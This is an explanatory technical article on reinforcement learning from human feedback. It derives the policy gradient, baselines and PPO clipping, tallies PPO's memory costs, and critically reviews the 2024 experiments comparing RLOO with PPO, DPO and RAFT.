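# RLOO, GRPO and DAPO: reinforcement learning for language models without a critic

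## RLHF with PPO and what it costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text from the internet, but a plausible continuation of a question may not be a helpful answer. RLHF converts human comparisons between answers into a numerical reward, then adjusts the model so that its answers earn more reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and video games, was the standard algorithm for that adjustment for several years. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization) are later algorithms for the same purpose. Each drops or changes a part of PPO that proved resource-intensive, noisy or unstable with language models.

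RLHF is now one of several methods used to train a model after pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces human judgement with a check, such as whether the final answer matches the correct one. PPO and its successors work with either kind of reward.

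### The three stages

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, and a complete answer sampled from it is a rollout. The method for training a policy on human feedback took the form that lasted with InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from earlier work on summarization to the full range of requests that customers sent.

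The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token.

Next comes the reward model, a language model whose output layer gives a single score instead of next-token probabilities. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers each, and every ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Training minimises, averaged over the pairs,

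$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. A one-point lead corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. In cross-validation, the reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so both the score and the preferences it estimates are noisy.

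This loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so the absolute level of the reward carries little information. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

The reinforcement learning stage needs prompts but no further human labels. InstructGPT used about 31,000. The policy answers, the reward model scores, and training maximises

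$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. An answer that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference model costs $\beta\log 2$, or about 0.014 points at InstructGPT's setting of $\beta=0.02$. The penalty exists because the reward model learned from answers resembling those of the starting model. Far from that territory its scores can be high for bad reasons.

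For a given reward the best policy under this objective has a closed form, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive from models of human choice:

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal policy reweights the reference model's answers by their reward, more sharply the smaller $\beta$ is. With $\beta=0.02$, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, the optimal policy makes it 148 times as probable as the other. A KL penalty this small is a weak restraint, so in practice much of the restraint presumably comes from the small learning rate and the limited length of a run.

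The recipe became famous because contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, scores fell on some standard language tests. Raising $\beta$ a hundredfold did not restore them, so Ouyang and colleagues instead mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning stage.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

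Maximising the objective requires its gradient, and here there is an obstacle. The reward depends on sampled text, and nobody can differentiate through a random choice of words. The policy gradient gets around this. Write $R(y)$ for the whole bracket above, reward minus KL penalty, and take a single prompt. The expected reward is a sum over all possible answers:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y).$$

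Treat $R(y)$ as a fixed number for each answer and differentiate. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, one can replace $\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$ by $\pi_\theta(y)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$:

$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The sum over every possible answer has become an average over sampled ones, which a computer can estimate. Lambert's book chapter on these algorithms, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes one factor in the product as the direction in parameter space that makes an action more likely, and the other as a number for how good the outcome was.

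The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward helps, and it does no harm to the average as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled answer:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so pushing all of them up by the same amount is impossible and the constant cancels. (The same identity justifies treating $R$ as fixed above. The KL term does contain $\theta$, but differentiating it adds only a multiple of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero.)

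A small example shows how a baseline affects noise. A prompt has two possible answers, A with reward 11 and B with reward 9, and a single parameter sets their probabilities, currently 50% each. For this parameter, $\nabla\log\pi$ is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. Sampling A gives a gradient estimate of $11\times0.5=5.5$, and sampling B gives $9\times(-0.5)=-4.5$. The average is 0.5, which slightly favors A, but the standard deviation of a single sample is 5, so it takes 100 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the average. With a baseline of 10 subtracted from the rewards, A gives $1\times0.5$ and B gives $(-1)\times(-0.5)$, both exactly 0.5, so the estimate has no noise. A badly chosen baseline can increase the noise. With $b=-10$, the standard deviation doubles from 5 to 10.

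The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better an answer did than expected. Some baseline is nearly essential because the level of a learned reward is so arbitrary. PPO and its successors differ most in how they obtain a good one.

### PPO, token by token

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for agents that act many times in sequence. The usual translation to language, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe it, makes every token an action. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Every token pays its own share of the KL penalty, and only the token that ends the answer receives the reward model's score:

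$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|s_t)}\;+\;\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{at the last token}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The baseline comes from a critic, or value model, which is a second network $V(s_t)$ trained to predict the total reward still to come from a partial answer. Training minimizes the squared error between its predictions and the observed totals. The critic's prediction depends only on the text before token $t$, so it is a valid baseline for that token. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) proved the identity above for baselines of this kind in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*.

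The critic can do more than supply a baseline. Its later predictions can also stand in for the observed reward, a substitution known as bootstrapping. Compare the critic's predictions immediately before and after a token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

If the predicted reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when a token appears, that token gets credit for 0.3, whatever happens afterwards. Generalized advantage estimation adds up these differences with shrinking weights:

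$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

The general formula also contains a discount factor for delayed rewards, which RLHF normally sets to 1. At $\lambda=0$, the estimate uses only the immediate change in prediction. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed total reward minus $V(s_t)$, without bootstrapping.

For example, a three-token answer might receive a final reward of 1 and no KL penalty. If the critic predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the first token and 0.6 after the second, the differences between successive predictions, with the final reward as the last value, are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4.

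| Setting | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| $\lambda=0.95$ | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The second token's advantage is negative at $\lambda=0$ and positive at $\lambda=1$. If the critic is right that this token was a mistake from which the answer recovered, $\lambda=0$ correctly discourages it, while $\lambda=1$ reinforces it. If the critic is wrong, $\lambda=0$ discourages a good token. Raising $\lambda$ therefore reduces the bias from the critic's errors but adds variance from the random sampling of the remaining tokens.

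PPO's own contribution concerns the reuse of data. Sampling answers is slow, so one wants several gradient steps from each batch. After the first step, however, the policy no longer matches the one that produced the answers, and the update becomes off-policy. The importance ratio corrects for the change:

$$\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that did the sampling. The ratio starts at 1 and moves as training changes the token's probability. Maximising $\rho_t\hat A_t$ without restraint would drive good tokens' ratios ever higher on the evidence of one batch, so PPO clips it:

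$$L=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

With the common setting $\epsilon=0.2$, four cases cover the behaviour.

| Advantage | Ratio | Value of the term | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | none: the token has risen enough |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | pushes the token up |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | none: the token has fallen enough |
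| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | pushes the token down |

Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability ratio further past the limit in the direction the advantage favours, but keeps the incentive to reverse a move in the wrong direction. The ratio can still drift past the limit because updates for other tokens change the same parameters.

Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse. Clipping compares the policy with the version that sampled the current batch, so the comparison restarts with each new batch, whereas the KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model throughout the run.

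The original evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The unclipped version averaged −0.39, lowered by one task where training ended far below random behaviour. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL-penalised alternative averaged 0.74. The policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, trained from scratch. A fine-tuned language model is a very different starting point, and it was unclear how much of PPO such a model needs.

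### Four models in memory

Three complaints about PPO in RLHF motivated the later algorithms, and the most obvious is its memory use. A PPO run keeps up to four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the total at close to four times the policy's parameter count. The critic's share of memory is larger than its parameter count suggests, because the critic is trained, and a parameter being trained takes up far more memory than a frozen one.

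The usual setup stores weights in 16-bit numbers, keeps a 32-bit master copy and updates it with the Adam optimizer. Ouyang and colleagues report these ingredients for InstructGPT. Each trained parameter then needs 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the master copy and 8 for the two running averages that Adam maintains, 16 in all. A frozen parameter needs only its 2-byte weight. For models of 7 billion parameters:

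| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic (trained) | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model (frozen) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | 252 GB |
| Total without the critic | | 140 GB |

Removing the critic saves 44% of this memory and reduces the minimum from four 80-gigabyte accelerators to two. Neither total includes activations (the intermediate results that training stores for computing gradients) or the memory for sampling answers, both of which can be large. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained policies of up to 6.9 billion parameters on machines with eight H100 accelerators, and for the largest they still moved the reference and reward models to CPU memory.

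The saving depends on the critic being as large as the policy. InstructGPT paired its 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter critic. By the same arithmetic, that critic takes up 96 GB out of about 3,260 GB, or 3%. Ouyang and colleagues said they used a small critic because a 175-billion-parameter reward model and critic would have greatly increased the computation, and because reward models of that size trained less stably, which made them poor starting points for a critic.

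### One reward for a whole answer

The critic's memory use would be justified if it produced accurate per-token values, but it is unclear whether a critic can learn them. In InstructGPT's setting, as Ouyang and colleagues describe it, the model receives a prompt, gives one answer and gets one reward, and the episode ends. PPO treats the same answer as a sequence of up to a thousand decisions, but apart from the KL terms, the only reward comes at the end. The critic has to estimate the value of every unfinished answer from that one reward.

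Practitioners commonly initialize the critic from the reward model, which was trained only on complete answers. Huang and colleagues printed a reward model's raw output after each token of one summary, which begins "Been with GF for". The output is −4.99 after "GF", −7.04 after "for", and +0.65 at the end of the summary. They report that outputs before the final token are almost always negative and carry no valid meaning as rewards. A critic initialized from this model would start with these outputs as its value estimates. At $\lambda=0$, and ignoring the KL term, the word "for" would then receive a meaningless advantage of about −2.

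Training eventually corrects the critic, but the studies disagree on how much its initialisation matters. Huang and colleagues favour starting from the reward model, citing earlier work in which this improved the first gradients. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, found that critics initialised from the reward model and from the supervised model converged to similar results. Their runs were more stable when they trained the critic alone for a while before updating the policy.

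The setting of $\lambda$ determines how much these errors matter. Huang and colleagues used 0.95 with summaries of at most 53 tokens. In the advantage estimate for the first token of a summary that long, the difference $\delta$ at the final token, where the reward arrives, has a weight of $0.95^{52}$, about 7%. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the longest that InstructGPT allowed, the weight is below one part in $10^{22}$, so the reward in effect influences the early tokens only through the critic's predictions. Schulman and colleagues warned in their 2015 paper on advantage estimation that bias is more harmful than variance. More samples average out noise, but a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. Setting $\lambda=1$ removes that bias however bad the critic is, and Ahmadian and colleagues later found that it worked best in their RLHF runs. At $\lambda=1$,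 though, the critic serves only as a baseline, and it takes a lot of compute and memory for that purpose.

### Runs that fail while the reward rises

PPO runs also go wrong easily, and the obvious measurements do not reveal it. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a plain PPO implementation. The training loss converged smoothly and the reward climbed, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. The policy had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model overrated, a failure they call pattern collapse. They could detect it from longer answers, unusually high probabilities for the generated tokens, and a sharp rise in the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

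They then tried the known remedies one at a time. Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation made no difference. Normalising rewards and clipping them to a narrow range kept training stable for a while, but the same warning signs kept rising. Clipping the advantages had a similar effect and was harder to tune. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying unpredictable, worked or failed depending on its exact coefficient and implementation. They came to regard the KL penalty as critical, at a strength of 0.05. They report that Anthropic had used 0.001 and seen no significant effect. Skipping supervised fine-tuning ruined the run.

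Their final combination, PPO-max, ran stably for 10,000 steps. On English harmlessness prompts, human judges preferred its answers 62% of the time and the supervised model's answers 5% of the time. The comparisons behind PPO-max are less reliable than this result, because most used a random subset of the Chinese data and the researchers stopped them once a trend seemed clear. They show that PPO can fail in these ways at this scale, but give less evidence about which remedy is best in general.

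Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts and documented more than 20 implementation details, several of which can spoil a run without raising an error. One is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so two passes over the same text give different probabilities. The importance ratio compares two such passes, so with dropout on it departs from 1 before any parameter has changed. Another detail is how to score answers that never reach the end-of-text token. The reward model was trained to score answers only at that token, so the score of an unfinished answer is undefined. The fix is to give every unfinished answer a score of −1.

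With these implementation details in place, PPO seemed more robust than its reputation suggests. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for all three stages and every model size, without tuning it, and ran four random seeds per size. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Some of the sensitivity that people attribute to PPO may therefore come from faulty implementations.

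At 1 billion parameters, however, two runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these policies wrote whole sentences without spaces. Yet both runs earned a higher total reward, the quantity PPO maximises, than the others, even after KL penalties of roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points at $\beta=0.05$. The reward model was probably the cause. At this size it agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes. Any algorithm that maximises the same reward faces this problem, with or without a critic.

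## RLOO and the return to simple policy gradients in 2024

In February 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues at the language model company Cohere proposed dropping most of PPO. They argued that its protections against noisy updates address a problem that RLHF hardly has. Training on simulated robots starts from random parameters, and a few bad updates can ruin a policy, whereas RLHF starts from a model that already writes sensible answers. They proposed using REINFORCE instead, the plain policy gradient method that Ronald Williams named in 1992. A version called RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt instead of from a critic.

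### Does a strong starting model need protection?

Ahmadian and colleagues examined the next-token probabilities of a supervised fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After the first token of an answer, the most probable token has about 60% of the probability at each step, and the top 16 together have more than 90%. Because so few tokens are likely, Ahmadian and colleagues expected gradient estimates to vary little, so bootstrapping would add bias while reducing variance only slightly. Earlier researchers had found REINFORCE too noisy for generating text, but they had trained from random or weak starting points.

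This measurement supports the argument only in part, and the experiments are stronger evidence for it. If the most likely token has a 60% probability at each of 60 steps, the chance of sampling it every time is about one in 20 trillion, so whole answers still differ a great deal. The gradient depends on how much the rewards of those answers differ, which cannot be determined from next-token probabilities.

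In one test, they trained Llama-7B with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue data, setting $\lambda$ to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ fell, so bootstrapping did not help in this setting. They read this as evidence that variance was already low enough, but an inaccurate critic would produce the same pattern, because lower values of $\lambda$ rely more on its predictions.

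They also found that clipping affected, on average, less than 5% of the loss per batch across all their datasets and models. Learning did not suffer when they turned it off for both the policy and the critic. They then removed the importance ratio too, with $\lambda=1$, which reduces PPO to a token-by-token policy gradient with a critic as its baseline. The reward with this method, which they call vanilla policy gradient, was if anything slightly higher. Clipping had little effect partly because they took only two gradient steps on each batch, and every ratio is 1 at the first step. Huang and colleagues went over each batch four times. The result is therefore good evidence that clipping is unnecessary when each batch gets little reuse, but weaker evidence for heavier reuse.

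### A whole answer as one action

Ahmadian and colleagues also argued that the whole answer should count as a single action. A language model's next state is just the existing text plus the token it chose, whereas a robot can't fully predict its next state because it doesn't fully control the world it acts on. They concluded that the problem reduces to a bandit, the reinforcement learning term for a task with one decision and one reward, in which the prompt is the only state that matters.

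This does not mean that training ignores the tokens. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)=\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t|s_t).$$

REINFORCE multiplies this whole sum by one advantage, so it reinforces every token in a good answer with the same weight, including any poor choices. Only averaging over many answers separates the good tokens from the poor ones.

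Treating the whole answer as one action differs less from a token-by-token method at $\lambda=1$ than it seems to. The token-by-token method also gives every token the full final reward, but its critic supplies a separate baseline at each position, and each token's return excludes KL penalties from earlier positions. For short answers with one final reward, there is reason to doubt that a critic's running predictions make a better baseline than a single number per answer. Tasks with many steps are a different case, and later researchers tested separately when a critic helps there.

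### The leave-one-out estimator

The simplest baseline for REINFORCE is the average of all rewards seen so far in training. It needs no extra network, but it is the same for every prompt. As a result, almost any response to an easy prompt gets a positive advantage, and almost any response to a hard prompt gets a negative one. Reward models make this worse because the level of their scores is arbitrary.

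A better baseline would estimate the expected reward for the current prompt. In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) sampled several solutions to the same problem and judged each against the others. Their workshop paper was about a model that plans routes for the travelling salesman problem. The formula is older, and slides for their follow-up, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), credit it to Mnih and Rezende (2016).

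For a language model, sample $k$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$ to a prompt independently, and write $R_i$ for the reward of answer $i$ with its KL penalty already subtracted. The baseline for answer $i$ is the average reward of the others:

$$b_i=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j,\qquad \hat g=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (R_i-b_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x).$$

The estimate $\hat g$ is unbiased because $b_i$ contains nothing that depends on $y_i$. The answers are independent draws, so the expectation of the baseline term splits into a product:

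$$\mathbb E\big[b_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)\big]=\mathbb E[b_i]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)\big]=\mathbb E[b_i]\cdot 0=0.$$

The second factor is zero, as shown earlier. What remains is the ordinary policy gradient, averaged over $k$ samples.

Suppose the model answers a maths problem four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with no KL penalty.

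| Answer | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The update makes the correct answer more likely and each wrong answer less likely. Each wrong answer has a third of the correct answer's weight, so the advantages sum to zero. If all four answers had been wrong, or all four right, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the update.

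Subtracting the average of all four rewards, including the answer's own, gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. These are the same numbers multiplied by three quarters. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, state the general identity:

$$R_i-b_i=\frac{k}{k-1}\,\big(R_i-\bar R\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average over the whole group. Including an answer's own reward therefore shrinks the gradient by a constant factor without changing its direction, and a larger learning rate makes up for it. GRPO, published in the same month as Ahmadian and colleagues' paper, starts from $R_i-\bar R$ and then also divides by the group's standard deviation.

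The two-answer example from the previous section shows how the leave-one-out baseline reduces noise. Answer A earns 11, answer B earns 9, each has a probability of 50%, and the true gradient is 0.5. With $k=2$, half of all draws produce the same answer twice, which gives an estimate of 0. The other half produce one of each, which gives advantages of 2 and −2 and an estimate of 1. The estimates average 0.5, equal to the true gradient, and their standard deviation is 0.5. Without a baseline, the standard deviation for two samples is 3.5. With four samples, it is 0.2 with the leave-one-out baseline and 2.5 without a baseline.

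With $k=2$ the update has an especially simple form:

$$\hat g=\frac{R_1-R_2}{2}\Big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1|x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2|x)\Big).$$

With two sampled answers per prompt, RLOO raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one in proportion to the gap between their rewards. Adding the same constant to both rewards therefore doesn't change the update.

RLOO requires sampling $k$ answers for each prompt, and Hugging Face describes generation as often the main bottleneck of online training in the documentation for its *RLOO Trainer*. Larger groups also bring diminishing returns. If rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, the advantages have variance $\sigma^2\,k/(k-1)$, which is $2\sigma^2$ for $k=2$ and $1.33\sigma^2$ for $k=4$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for a perfect baseline. Beyond about four answers, the baseline improves little, and further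 samples help mainly by averaging.

### The experiments

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using the same TL;DR dataset as Huang and colleagues, and on HH dialogue. They trained Pythia-6.9B on both tasks and Llama-7B on dialogue. For each combination of model and dataset, every method that needs a reward model used the same one. GPT-4 compared the trained model's outputs on 1,000 test prompts with the dataset's reference summaries or preferred dialogue answers. GPT-4 could rate two dialogue answers as equal, so a win rate below 50% on dialogue doesn't necessarily mean more losses than wins.

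Two of the competing methods do not use a policy gradient. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no reward model. RAFT (reward ranked fine-tuning) samples $k$ answers, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains on it as if a person had written it.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
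| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, k=2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, k=4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, k=2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| RAFT, k=4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four answers beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. In the rows between them, removing bootstrapping and clipping, which turns PPO into vanilla policy gradient, gained 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Replacing the critic with a moving average and treating the answer as one action gained only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 more. The critic, a second trained network of billions of parameters, was thus no better a baseline than a moving average, which is perhaps the strongest evidence against it. The group baseline with $k=2$ then added 3.5, 9.7 and 6.9 points.

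Some of that last gain may come from more data. The runs took the same number of steps for every value of $k$, so a larger $k$ meant more answers in total. REINFORCE with one answer per prompt is therefore the fairer comparison with PPO, and it scored 3.1 points higher than PPO on summaries.

On dialogue with Pythia, RLOO's win rate was 3.9 points higher with $k=2$ than with $k=4$. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error in the difference between two win rates is around 2.2 points, so this reversal could easily be chance. Still, it suggests that doubling the number of answers per prompt does not guarantee a better model. Across the three settings, RLOO averaged 61.3 with two answers and 61.9 with four.

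RAFT also draws $k$ answers, but it discards all except the best. RLOO with two answers had a higher average win rate than RAFT with four (59.5). To test how both methods handle unreliable rewards, the researchers added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5 to the reward model's scores. Both lost reward, but RAFT lost far more at 3 and 5. RAFT depends on identifying the best answer, and noise often gives a worse one the highest score. In RLOO, noise that is independent of the answer acts like a random baseline and cancels on average.

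They also varied the KL penalty for Pythia on the dialogue task, with $k=2$. At $\beta=0.1$, RLOO and RAFT ended equally far from the reference model, but RLOO earned more reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and drifted further from the reference model, although a stronger penalty should hold a policy closer. The noise test, however, covers only random errors, not the consistent overrating of certain patterns that Zheng and colleagues had observed.

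### Was the PPO baseline a fair one?

PPO's score of 32.0 on dialogue with Llama looks suspicious. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with $k=4$ and 104.4 for DPO. The judge had to pick the more helpful response, and an answer of a dozen words is rarely the more helpful one. PPO was also worse than any other method at predicting the dialogue answers people preferred, with a perplexity of 40.4 against 27.6 for RLOO. These results suggest that the run went wrong, but they aren't enough to tell whether the fault lay with PPO itself or with this configuration.

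Ahmadian and colleagues report little tuning. They tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and all methods ended up with $10^{-6}$. Both lists included that rate, so the extra attempt gave RLOO no direct advantage. They report no similar search over PPO's other settings, though PPO has many more of these than RLOO. Small choices in these settings can shorten answers. Huang and colleagues found that reward whitening, which divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation, made PPO's summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but summaries of equal length did about as well with it as without.

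Other results from 2024 show PPO doing much better. Huang and colleagues' best PPO run reached a win rate of nearly 80%, while Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO scored 67.6 on the same summarization task with the same base model. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge and sampled a million summaries, about three times as many as Ahmadian and colleagues' 600 steps of 512 would produce.

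Comparisons within a single codebase avoid that difficulty. In *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), Hugging Face took the supervised and reward models from Huang and colleagues and trained the 6.9-billion-parameter policy with RLOO. With $k=2$ it won 78.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, slightly above the best figure in the original paper. Hugging Face described RLOO as competitive with PPO, a more modest claim than Ahmadian and colleagues made. *REBEL* (2024), which introduced a rival method that fits the policy to reward differences, also used Pythia models on TL;DR summaries. PPO, RLOO with $k=4$ and REBEL had the highest win rates in that study, and their results were comparable. The ten-point gap on summaries therefore looks specific to one PPO setup.

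Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) similarly challenge the dialogue result in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They trained Llama-2-7B, a slightly newer model than Ahmadian and colleagues used, on the HH data and had GPT-4 compare PPO's answers directly with DPO's. PPO won 42% of the comparisons, lost 30% and tied the rest, whereas in Ahmadian and colleagues' table DPO had almost twice PPO's win rate.

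Xu and colleagues traced good PPO results to three choices. They normalised the advantages, used large batches, and let the reference model follow the policy slowly as a moving average of its parameters. The effect was dramatic on APPS, a set of programming problems, with a 34-billion-parameter model. These are the shares of introductory problems for which at least one of five programs passed all the tests:

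| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| Plain PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% |
| + large batches | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% |

Plain PPO cut the starting model's success rate by more than half, but PPO with three adjustments raised it. A researcher who tested only the plain version would have concluded that PPO does harm. On HH dialogue, though, the adjustments made little difference. The score from a separate evaluation model was 0.532 before PPO, 0.706 with the plain version and 0.718 with all three adjustments. Their absence is therefore unlikely to explain Ahmadian and colleagues' 16-token answers, and something else was probably wrong.

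Xu and colleagues did not test RLOO, so their results do not show that tuned PPO beats it. Together, the 2024 studies support the view that RLOO performs about as well as a well-built PPO on short answers with one reward at the end, and has fewer parts to get wrong. They do not support the claim that RLOO leads PPO by 10 to 32 points.

Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. They did not study over-optimisation, in which reward rises while quality falls, and a method that raises reward more efficiently might over-optimise sooner. They used no human judges and did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human preferences. They also left open how a leave-one-out baseline would perform when each token counts as a separate action and rewards arrive partway through an answer.

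### Memory, speed and a rounding problem

The savings in memory and time are easier to establish than the gains in quality. Hugging Face measured 50–70% less accelerator memory for RLOO than for PPO, depending on model size. Training was twice as fast with 1-billion-parameter models and up to three times as fast with 6.9 billion. The memory saving exceeds the 44% calculated earlier for four equally large models, presumably because that figure leaves out the critic's activations. Larger groups reduce these savings. In the REBEL paper's measurements with 2.8-billion-parameter models, RLOO with $k=4$ took longer and needed more peak memory than REBEL, which generates two answers per prompt. RLOO with $k=2$ used about the same time and memory as REBEL.

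Hugging Face's version of RLOO brought back PPO's clipped loss, which has the same gradient as REINFORCE as long as the policy has not changed since sampling. Treating the answer as one action is a weakness here, because the importance ratio is then the product of all the token ratios, and small changes compound. If each of 60 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the product is 1.8, far outside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

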